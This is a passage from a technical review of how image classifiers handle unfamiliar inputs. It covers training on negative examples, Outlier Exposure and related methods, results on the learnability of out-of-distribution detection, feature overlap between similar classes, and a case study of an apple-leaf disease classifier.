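Averaging over plausible networks doesn't change the training data, so it adds no information about penguins. A designer can add that information by including pictures that show neither a cat nor a dog, called negative examples, and training the network to reject them or be unsure about them. Linden and Kindermann proposed the method in 1989, when they showed that digit readers accept random patterns. Vasconcelos writes that Smieja and Mühlenbein proposed it again in 1992, and Bromley and Denker (1993) used it on a digit reader in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Yaeger, Lyon and Webb list negative training among the techniques in the handwriting recogniser of Apple's Newton MessagePad, an early handheld computer.

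### An extra class or equal outputs

There are two ways to train on negative examples. One is to add a "reject" output and make it the correct answer for every negative example. The loss is then ordinary cross-entropy with one more class.

The other keeps the original outputs and changes their targets. In a digit reader with ten separate sigmoid outputs, all ten targets are 0 for a negative example. Softmax outputs can't all be low, because they add up to one, so with K classes each target is 1/K. The loss is

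average cross-entropy on familiar examples + β × average of D on negative examples

where β is a chosen weight and D is the relative entropy between equal probabilities and the network's own:

D = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K − log K

D is zero when all the probabilities are equal, and 1.81 for the penguin that gets 99.3% for "cat". The gradient for a logit is still the output minus its target. For the "cat" logit, that is 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493 for this penguin and 0.993 − 1 = −0.007 for a cat photograph with the same confidence. If β is 1, the penguin's gradient is over 70 times as large as the cat's. Training on penguins should therefore soon make the network less confident about penguins, but it is much less certain to make the network less confident about walruses.

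### Random patterns and real letters

Vasconcelos tested this with the digit reader that he showed 7,800 letters. He trained a second network of the same size on the same digits plus random black-and-white patterns, which he generated during training. As before, a network accepts an image only if its largest output exceeds the second largest by a given margin.

| Margin | Standard: digits correct | Standard: letters rejected | With negatives: digits correct | With negatives: letters rejected |
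|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.4% | 17% | 87.2% | 28% |
| 0.35 | 84.4% | 32% | 80.3% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 80.8% | 46% | 79.4% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 81.3% | 48% | 80.2% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 72.9% | 64% | 78.4% | 60% |

Negative training seems to have helped the networks reject letters, but only slightly. It raised letter rejection by 11 percentage points at a margin of 0.15 and lowered it by 4 at 0.65, but both figures are misleading because the share of digits read correctly changed too. At 0.55, where the networks read about the same number of digits, negative training raised letter rejection by 5 points. At 0.65, the network trained with negatives read many more digits than the standard one. Interpolating between the last two rows, we can estimate that a standard network that read as many digits (78.4%) would have rejected about 54% of the letters, so negative training probably helped here as well.

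Vasconcelos judged the method unreliable because it depends on whether the random patterns represent the inputs the network should reject, and designers usually know little about those inputs in advance. Random patterns are scattered dots, while letters are made of strokes, so a network can learn to reject the patterns without learning to reject letters. When he inverted a network trained with negative examples, the images it accepted looked slightly more like digits but were still very indistinct. He argued that a practical method should use only the information in the known classes. One of his proposals added a "guard unit" for each class, which stored a composite of that class's training images and blocked any input that was too different from it.

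Random negatives work much better when there are few possible inputs. In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Roos (2020) used images of only three pixels, so every possible image is a point in a cube. The two classes were ramps, pairs of neighbouring pixels that get brighter or darker from left to right. Images that show a ramp fill about 0.2% of the cube, but after ordinary training the two class regions filled all of it. Roos then replaced half the training images with uniform noise labelled as a "null" class, and the two regions shrank to fit closely around the real ramps.

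If each pixel's range is divided into ten intervals, the space of three-pixel images has 1,000 cells, and a few thousand noise images reach nearly all of them. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so their space has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, too many for noise to cover. Roos added two kinds of negatives that resemble digits more closely than noise does: averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed near 99%. The best networks put nearly all adversarial examples in the null class, but Roos had made these examples to fool a network trained without negatives. Such examples are easier to defend against than ones made to fool the network being tested.

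### Noise, worst-case noise and photographs

Hein and colleagues' methods, CEDA and ACET, keep the original classes and train on noise as examples to reject. CEDA penalizes the network's confidence on noise images. ACET first searches near each noise image for the image that gets the highest confidence, then penalizes the confidence on that image. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on ordinary noise did not protect their network against altered noise, and ACET's search addresses this weakness.

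Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) drew the examples to reject from large collections of real images or text, a method they called Outlier Exposure. It trains the network to give every class equal probability on these examples, as in the loss above.

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares all three methods on several kinds of unfamiliar images. The table shows mean confidence, which can't be lower than 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks or 1% for CIFAR-100 networks. "Worst-case noise" is noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

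| Trained on | Shown | Standard | CEDA | ACET | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 27% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 59% | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| MNIST | Letters | 82% | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 87% | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case noise | 99% | 43% | 10% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84% | 72% | 82% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86% | 80% | 82% | 81% |
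| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 48% | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 63% | 65% | 65% |

The improvement is largest on inputs that resemble the negatives. CEDA and ACET reduced confidence on uniform noise to the minimum but hardly changed the MNIST network's confidence on letters, much as in the 1995 experiment. Outlier Exposure did best on house numbers, which are photographs, but left the CIFAR-10 network 91% confident on worst-case noise.

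All three methods made the CIFAR-100 networks more confident about both kinds of unfamiliar photograph. CEDA did this even though it lowered mean confidence in familiar photographs from 83% to 80%. The methods also increased the error rate on familiar images, from 5.8% to between 6.8% and 8.6% on CIFAR-10. However, Tang and colleagues ran these tests to promote their own method, and other researchers have had much better results with real photographs as negatives.

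With an extra class, Rashid and colleagues' classifier rejected most unfamiliar images, and Meinke and Hein's network trained on background images was much better than a standard one at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. However, Meinke and Hein took their background images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that includes the CIFAR photographs. They removed the shared photographs, but the remaining images were still of the same general kind as the test images. Their result shows that suitable negative examples can help a great deal, but it provides little evidence about inputs unlike those examples.

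### Where the negatives have to lie

A designer who can't cover every unfamiliar input might instead surround the known classes with negative examples. Vasconcelos had done this by hand in two dimensions, and his network formed closed regions. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed generating these examples automatically and training the network to assign equal probability to every class when given one. They hoped that making the network less confident at the edge of the data would also make it less confident farther away.

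Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that training a classifier to give equal outputs at the edge of the training data usually won't keep its confidence low further out. Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move outward in almost every direction, unless two or more logits tie for the fastest growth. Equal outputs at the edge don't guarantee such a tie.

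The body-weight classifier shows what can go wrong. Suppose the log-odds of "dog" are 4 at 10 kg, and negative examples at 15 kg pull them down to 0. If the log-odds continue along the same straight line, they reach −12 at 30 kg, and the classifier assigns a 99.9994% probability to the penguin being a cat.

The same straight-line behaviour can help when the classifier has a reject class. Say the "reject" logit is 4 below the highest logit among the known classes at 10 kg and 4 above it at 15 kg. If the gap keeps changing at the same rate, the "reject" logit is 28 above the others at 30 kg. The classifier then rejects the penguin with near certainty, although no negative example weighed more than 15 kg.

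Vernekar and colleagues trained both designs on two round clusters of points in a plane, with negatives just outside the clusters, then tested them on points from a much larger square. The network trained towards equal outputs was highly confident about many distant points, while the one with a reject class rejected the distant points. Networks with sigmoid units behaved similarly, but less extremely. When the negatives covered the whole square, both designs worked.

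They could not prove that a reject class always has the highest logit far from the data, because that logit may change slope along the way. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, the ordinary extra class did not always reject distant noise.

The negatives also have to surround each class completely. Kimin Lee and colleagues generated theirs with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They added a term that favours examples the classifier is unsure about. In their demonstration the examples followed the edge of the data, but Vernekar and colleagues pointed out that the classifier had already been trained on negatives from that edge. When the classifier hadn't been trained this way, the GAN's examples were close to the clusters but left part of the edge uncovered, even after much tuning. The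 data in this test had only two dimensions, and covering the edge of a set of photographs is far harder.

### Blending training images

Tang and colleagues' own method places negatives between familiar images. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost:

1. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a code, which is a list of 256 numbers for small images.
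2. Optimal transport moves a uniform distribution onto these codes, so that each code receives an equal share and the average squared distance is as small as possible. This divides the space into flat-sided cells, one for each training image. A point z belongs to the image i for which yᵢ · z + hᵢ is largest, where yᵢ is the image's code and hᵢ is an offset that the method adjusts until the shares are equal.
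3. At the border between two cells, the destination jumps from one code to another. The method ranks borders by the angle between the two codes and keeps the 10% with the largest angles.
4. For each of these borders, the method picks a random point and blends the two codes into λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ. The weight λ depends on the point's distances to the centres of the two cells. If it is three times as far from the centre of cell j as from that of cell i, λ is 0.75.
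5. The autoencoder turns the blended code back into an image, which usually mixes features of both originals.

Half of each training batch consists of these images, and the network learns to give them equal probabilities. (The printed loss lacks a minus sign and would do the opposite, but the text describes the rule given here.)

The blended images lie between the classes, the only region where a perceptron rejected points in Vasconcelos's two-dimensional experiments. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network nevertheless classified them with a mean confidence of 91%. Training on them lowered its mean confidence in house numbers from 84% to 13%, and in CIFAR-100 photographs from 86% to 65%. On MNIST, it lowered confidence in letters from 82% to 50%, whereas training on noise or real photographs had made almost no difference. Blending images without using the borders worked much less well.

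Lower average confidence doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar images easy to detect. A threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs accepted only 1.2% of house-number images, but it also accepted 63% of CIFAR-100 photographs.

In Tang and colleagues' own results, the error rate rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, although they state that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. The benefit on ImageNet was also small. The share of unfamiliar photographs that passed the same kind of threshold, averaged over five sources, fell from 65.2% to 63.2%. The calibration figures for ImageNet are inconsistent. A mean confidence of 88.9% with an accuracy of 73.6% implies a calibration error of at least 15 percentage points, but the study reports 2.7.

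### When no method can learn to detect everything

Each kind of negative example leaves out some unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to analyze whether any method could learn to detect all unfamiliar inputs. This theory is about when a method that learns from a sample is guaranteed to do well on new data. The researchers extended their analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

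In their definition, a method receives n labelled examples from the known classes and no negatives. It then chooses a classifier from a fixed set, such as all networks of a certain design. Detection is learnable if

average error of the chosen classifier − lowest error in the set ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The error counts both wrong labels for familiar inputs and failures to reject unfamiliar ones. The same ε(n) has to hold for every combination of familiar data, unfamiliar data and proportions that the guarantee is meant to cover.

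If all combinations are allowed, no method can achieve this, except in the trivial case where every classifier in the set rejects the same inputs. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose the classifier receives only 8 kg animals, some of them dogs and the rest foxes. If 10% are foxes, accepting every animal as a dog gives the lowest error, 10%. If 90% are foxes, rejecting every animal gives the lowest error, also 10%. The training data contain no foxes and are identical in both cases, so the method can't determine which rule is better. The wrong rule has an error of 90%, 80 percentage points above the minimum, and training on more dogs wouldn't reduce that gap.

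Ruling out overlap is not enough. Suppose that cats weigh exactly 4 kg, dogs exactly 8 kg and foxes exactly 6 kg, and that every available classifier accepts animals up to some cutoff and rejects heavier ones. Accepting the dogs then means accepting the foxes. If there are as many cats as dogs, a cutoff above 8 kg is best when fewer than a third of the animals are foxes, and a cutoff between 4 and 6 kg is best when more than a third are. Again, the training data don't show which case applies.

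A more flexible set of classifiers could accept 4 kg and 8 kg but reject 6 kg. However, any fixed limit on flexibility leaves some arrangement that the set can't handle. The 2024 paper measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. It proves that detection is not learnable, even without overlap, if

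- the VC dimension is finite, as it generally is for neural networks of a fixed design,
- every input is rejected by at least one classifier in the set, and
- there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier can accept.

Measuring success by AUROC instead of error leads to similar impossibility results.

For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but this helps little in practice. With one known class, a method could memorise its training images and reject everything else. It would never accept an image from outside the class, and with enough training images it would accept nearly every image from within it. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, so no real training set would be large enough. The 2024 paper also proves that, with one known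 class and finitely many inputs, such detection is learnable only if the set of classifiers contains every possible way of dividing the inputs into accepted and rejected, except perhaps the one that rejects them all.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Detection becomes learnable if the designer can restrict which data may appear. One result assumes that the inputs are bounded and that familiar data can come from only a finite list of sources, as in research that uses a few fixed datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each familiar source and any tolerance, however small, the set of candidate classifiers must contain a single classifier whose error is within that tolerance of the minimum, both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar source allowed with it.

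For example, suppose every cat and dog weighs at most 14 kg and every unfamiliar animal weighs more. A classifier that separates cats from dogs as well as possible and rejects anything above 14 kg meets the condition, whichever unfamiliar animals appear. If the unfamiliar animals can also include 8 kg foxes, no classifier meets the condition.

The 2024 paper obtains a related result by limiting how concentrated or sparse the inputs can be. It also concludes that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. It generally recommends designing different methods for different situations, since no single method can be expected to work in all of them.

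The training data can't confirm that such an assumption is true. Negative examples provide some evidence about unfamiliar inputs, which the theorems don't account for, but only about inputs related to those examples. A training set that includes wolves still doesn't show how many of the 8 kg animals will be foxes.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case covered, from non-uniform learnability, where the necessary size can vary by case. Several cases that are impossible under the uniform requirement become learnable under the weaker, non-uniform one, and they give an algorithm for each learnable case. But a designer who doesn't know which case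 applies may still be unable to tell in advance how many examples are enough.

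## Unseen classes that resemble known ones

A classifier given only body weight can't distinguish an 8 kg fox from an 8 kg dog. A photograph shows many differences between them, but a network trained on cats and dogs may have discarded those differences by its last layer.

A bird classifier trained only on crows and gulls can separate them by colour, because crows are black and gulls are mostly white. A raven, which was not in the training data, is as black as a crow but has a heavier bill and a wedge-shaped tail. Features for bills and tails would barely reduce the training loss, so the network may not learn any. In that case, a raven produces the same final activations as a crow, and because of this feature overlap, no score computed from those activations can distinguish the two.

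Partial overlap also limits how well a detector can separate two classes. If the activations of crows and ravens overlap by 70%, the shares of each species that a detector accepts can differ by at most 30 percentage points. A detector that accepts 95% of crows must therefore accept at least 65% of ravens.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates the problem using a network trained on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. Dogs share the features that distinguish cats from trucks, and the network's activations for dogs largely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

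*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves an extreme version of this for training data from a single domain, where every image is of the same general kind. If a network keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels, its activations contain nothing about the features that mark the domain, so it can't use those features to detect an image from another domain. Real networks may not discard this much, but the paper extends the argument to networks that keep a little information about the domain and concludes that detection is still unreliable.

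### How much of the error comes from overlap

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu estimated how often overlap causes softmax to miss unfamiliar images. They trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They then compared how well softmax entropy and a density model of the final activations detected the unfamiliar images. They attributed the density model's improvement over softmax to extrapolation, in which an unfamiliar image falls outside the known clusters but still gets high confidence, and its remaining errors to overlap. The extrapolation category also includes cases where familiar images get low confidence because they are ambiguous.

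| Trained on | AUROC: softmax entropy | AUROC: density model | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The published table gives 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but only 10.7 fits the other figures.)

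Overlap was a bigger problem than extrapolation on average, but this varied with the training data. Extrapolation was the main problem for networks trained on digits and clothing, and overlap for those trained on colour photographs. The method may overestimate overlap, because it counts every failure of the density model as overlap, even those a better model would avoid.

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs very far from the training data. It doesn't explain overlap between classes, because a classifier can mistake a raven for a crow even when the raven is close to that data. Lowering confidence with distance therefore doesn't help with ravens. Comparing several plausible networks may not help either. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures how much predictions vary when the weights change slightly, and reports that this measure can fail when an unfamiliar input closely resembles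 a known class.

Pearce and colleagues argued that examples with only a few input variables give a misleading picture of softmax. In such examples, the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to magnify a familiar one, and the network has few features to filter out. For deep networks, they proposed a rough formula:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s × (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here K is the number of classes, s is the overall strength of the final activations, and c is how closely their pattern matches the best-fitting class (1 is a perfect match). The formula assumes that the last layer's weights point in evenly spread directions. With ten classes, s = 10 and c = 0.9, the confidence is 99.96%. Halving s to 5 lowers it to 94.6%, and reducing c to 0.5 as well lowers it to 70%. Unfamiliar images often have a lower s and c than familiar ones, but a raven that produces the same activations as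 a crow also has the same s and c.

To test whether networks filter inputs in this way, Pearce and colleagues trained one on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it most confidently classified as each digit were noisy but had recognisable features of that digit. This supports the idea of filtering, although results on random patterns are weak evidence about new classes that share features with known ones.

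Training on a broader range of images first can reduce overlap. When Pearce and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean plants, the density model separated each collection from the other four almost perfectly. However, these collections have little in common, and separating flowers from satellite images is much easier than separating a known kind of flower from an unseen kind.

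### Detecting the absence of familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on logits work mainly by detecting missing familiar features rather than new ones. The "dog" logit is a weighted sum in which features such as floppy ears have positive weights. A penguin activates few of these features, so its "dog" logit is low, and if its "cat" logit is also low, a detector can reject it. The penguin's flippers don't affect the logits unless the network has a feature that responds to them.

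In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class had about ten active features (activations above 1), compared with about six for an image from one of the other four classes.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer examined which features lower the logit. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, and used seven others, including cats and cars, as new classes. To find which features depended on the object, they blurred the object in each test image but left the background sharp. For the new image with the lowest maximum logit, the features that normally respond to the predicted object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of a total reduction of about 7.5. Across all 857 new images, these features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

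Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- The largest logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis score, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. The AUROC was 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10, and 75.7% against 54.0% on CIFAR-100.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67% to 54%.
- Training on additional classes should produce more informative features. Adding 80 other classes to a network with ten known CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten original logits.

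The first result doesn't hold everywhere. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis score was the best detector for CIFAR-100 networks, but their unfamiliar images came from different collections. Dietterich and Guyer used held-out classes from the same collection, which are harder to separate from the known ones. The third result could also have another explanation, because the additional classes resemble the unseen ones and so work much like negative examples. The blurring experiments are the most direct evidence for the hypothesis.

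*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results that also fit this explanation. Unfamiliar photographs were harder to detect after resizing than after cropping. Cropping breaks up the overall structure of the image and so removes more of its familiar features.

The hypothesis predicts that a classifier will fail to detect a new object when a familiar one appears in the same image. If a photograph shows a dog next to a penguin, the dog activates all the usual dog features, so the "dog" logit stays high and the penguin goes undetected. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this prediction. They suggested locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, which requires a method that can locate objects from unseen classes.

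### New features that the logits ignore

A network sometimes responds to new features, but the response barely affects the logits. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to small weights in the last layer. If a feature has a weight of 0.01 for "dog", raising its activation from 0 to 5 adds only 0.05 to the "dog" logit. Small weights are useful for known classes, because the "dog" logit should not depend on features that only matter for other classes. But they also hide unusual activations that could reveal a new object.

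The COSTARR score therefore uses both the activations and their products with the weights. It compares the two sets of numbers with their averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared COSTARR scores with logits for 40 images from one ImageNet class and 40 images of other things that the network confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. The final activations of the unfamiliar images did not overlap with those of the known class.

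Rabinowitz and colleagues also question whether unfamiliar images generally produce weaker activations, as Pearce and colleagues and Dietterich and Guyer found. They cite earlier work in which unfamiliar images produced stronger activations, and they see no consistent pattern across classes and networks.

A better score than softmax can help detect new classes when the network still holds the information needed to distinguish them. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes an experiment with an electronic nose, which identifies diseases of plant roots from the gases they give off. The network's precision and recall were at least 97% for each of its six known classes, but its softmax output was a poor detector of new ones. The Mahalanobis distance in a five-unit layer of the same network reached an AUROC of 97.1% and detected 87.3%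 of new samples with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Some new features never reach the last layer. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors that rely only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network represents poorly.

### Easy and hard unseen classes

Many tests of unseen classes don't require a network to recognise subtle differences. In one standard test, a classifier trained on vehicles has to reject animals such as bees and porcupines, which it might do using simple differences in colour or texture. Vaze and colleagues created the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test more specific differences. It contains species of birds, models of cars, variants of aircraft and the much broader classes of ImageNet.

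For the birds, Vaze and colleagues used labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They calculated how often each attribute appeared in each species, then compared the 100 unseen species with the 100 known ones. They put unseen species that closely matched a known one in the "hard" group and the least similar ones in the "easy" group. For ImageNet, they measured similarity by the distance between classes in a tree of categories.

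The table shows the AUROC for the largest logit and for ARPL, a leading specialised method that trains the network to keep each class far from points representing everything else. For birds and aircraft, "hard" also includes classes of medium difficulty.

| Dataset | Largest logit: easy | Largest logit: hard | ARPL: easy | ARPL: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
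| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 74.0% |

Similarity to known classes affected AUROC much more than the number of unseen classes did. On ImageNet, moving from the easy group to the hard one lowered AUROC by five to six points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for when a classifier confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one.

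An average over all unseen images can hide the most dangerous errors. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) therefore uses a measure limited to unseen images to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence. On the bird dataset, a softmax detector accepted 16.3% of all unseen images but 44.2% of these. The measure disadvantages softmax by design, because it selects the images on which softmax does worst. It is still relevant to a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person and acts on the rest automatically.

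Their alternative tests whether there is enough evidence that the image belongs to the predicted class. For example, it checks whether the image's activations are close to training examples of that class, closer to them than to examples of any other class, and surrounded by examples with the same label. The worst score determines the result, so a good score on one check can't compensate for failing another. Another check measures how far the activations lie outside the range of directions found in the training data.

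This method accepted only 19.8% of the high-confidence unseen birds and 7.1% of the high-confidence unseen aircraft, fewer than other detectors accepted when they rejected the same share of known images. But it also rejected 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft, which would make it impractical for most uses.

### Whether accurate classifiers are better detectors

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting new classes. Across three methods and the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for unseen ones had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On ImageNet, the correlation across many network designs was 0.88 for the hard unseen classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

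Improvements to training alone, including training for longer and using more varied image alterations, raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 57.7% to 82.7% on a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unseen classes. Replacing softmax confidence with the largest logit added only 0.3 points. Some of the progress attributed to specialised methods may therefore have come from better training.

Vaze and colleagues explained the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, a network that minimises cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated, so a more accurate network's confidence should be more trustworthy. But a network trained on crows and gulls can be well calibrated on those classes and still be confident that a raven is a crow.

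Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) challenged the general claim in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained in different ways. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 above that level and 0.04 over the whole range.

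The rise at low accuracy is hard to interpret because most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and that training may itself affect detection. The decline at high accuracy was very slight on average but pronounced for some detectors. Krumpl and colleagues linked the decline to training methods such as blending images, which improve accuracy but also make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more in the network's activations.

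These findings are compatible with those of Vaze and colleagues, who mostly compared different designs or improved weak baselines. A larger network can improve both accuracy and detection, while a change in training can improve only one of them.

Part of the correlation may also come from errors on known classes. For softmax confidence, Krumpl and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.7% between unfamiliar images and correctly classified familiar ones, but only 67.7% between unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones. If these two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would increase the overall AUROC by 2.3 points without making the network any better at recognising unfamiliar images. These errors can't be the full explanation, because the AUROC for correctly classified images alone rose and fell in the same way.

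In a test by Chen and colleagues on the aircraft dataset, better features seemed to make confident errors more common. They replaced the features of a ResNet-50 with those of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and classified correctly rose from 10% to 50%. Among unseen aircraft classified with at least 90% confidence, the share it accepted rose from 48% to 87%. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks were confident about different images and the two systems rejected different shares of known aircraft. But it shows that better features don't automatically prevent confident mistakes on similar classes.

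### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that no adjustment to these scores can solve the underlying problem, because they measure how certain the classifier is about which known class to choose or how unusual its activations are, rather than whether the input belongs to an unseen class.

The difference causes errors in both directions. Some ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so the network is reasonably unsure which label to give. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from images of unseen classes was only about 60%. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as about familiar photographs.

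To estimate how much information the activations contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with this advantage, the classifier made errors on the harder datasets. The 2025 paper treats these errors as irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one can't.

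In the experiments, limiting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions among the activations raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. Some of the errors that Pearce and colleagues attributed to overlap may therefore have come from a density model that gave weight to irrelevant directions, rather than from overlap. However, finding the useful directions required unfamiliar examples, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

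In one experiment, adding an "anything else" class worked only for images similar to the negative examples. The network's known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its negative examples were cups and skyscrapers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The scores can still be useful despite this argument, and the paper recommends extensive pretraining on many classes. Larger models and more data reduced the errors slowly. The largest model tested was a version of DINOv2 pretrained on images from across the internet. With that model, the linear classifier's AUROC on unseen ImageNet classes was still more than five points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

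## Medical and plant-disease classifiers outside their list of diagnoses

A skin classifier that labels a scar as a carcinoma can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and one that labels an unlisted cancer as benign can delay treatment. Most studies of such errors are laboratory tests on stored images, and only a few follow classifiers that doctors used on their own patients.

### An apple-disease classifier shown cars and flowers

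Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using a classifier for photographs of apple leaves. The classifier had five classes: scab, rust, powdery mildew, frog-eye leaf spot and healthy. Shah started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a fairly small convolutional network, and trained it further on 8,527 of the 15,675 leaf images. The unfamiliar images, from three other collections, showed cars, textures and flowers.

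The baseline score was softmax confidence. Shah then replaced softmax with five separate sigmoid outputs, as in the early digit readers. Three other methods in the table also trained on negative examples. These were 1,600 photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel them with high confidence. Leaf accuracy is the average over the five classes.

| Method | Negative examples | Leaf accuracy | AUROC: cars | AUROC: textures | AUROC: flowers |
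|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score, same network | No | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate sigmoid outputs | No | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy score with further training | Yes | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | Yes | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

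The softmax network was no better than chance at telling cars from leaves, and on average it was more confident about flowers than about leaves. It gave one flower a near-certain diagnosis. The study's text gives the AUROC for flowers as 58% instead of 41.5%. The two figures add up to about 100%, so one of them may come from reversing the ranking, but both are too low for a useful detector.

Shah also reports a false positive rate of 100% for cars and flowers at a true positive rate of 95%, but doesn't say which images count as positives. For cars, this means either that a threshold accepting 95% of the leaves also accepts every car, or that one catching 95% of the cars also rejects every leaf. With separate sigmoid outputs, the false positive rate was still 90% for cars and 75% for flowers. Replacing softmax therefore helped considerably without reducing accuracy, but most of the problem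 remained.

Shah ignored the softmax output and measured how far an image's activations in the same network were from those of the five nearest training images. This distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%, so feature overlap doesn't fully explain the failure.

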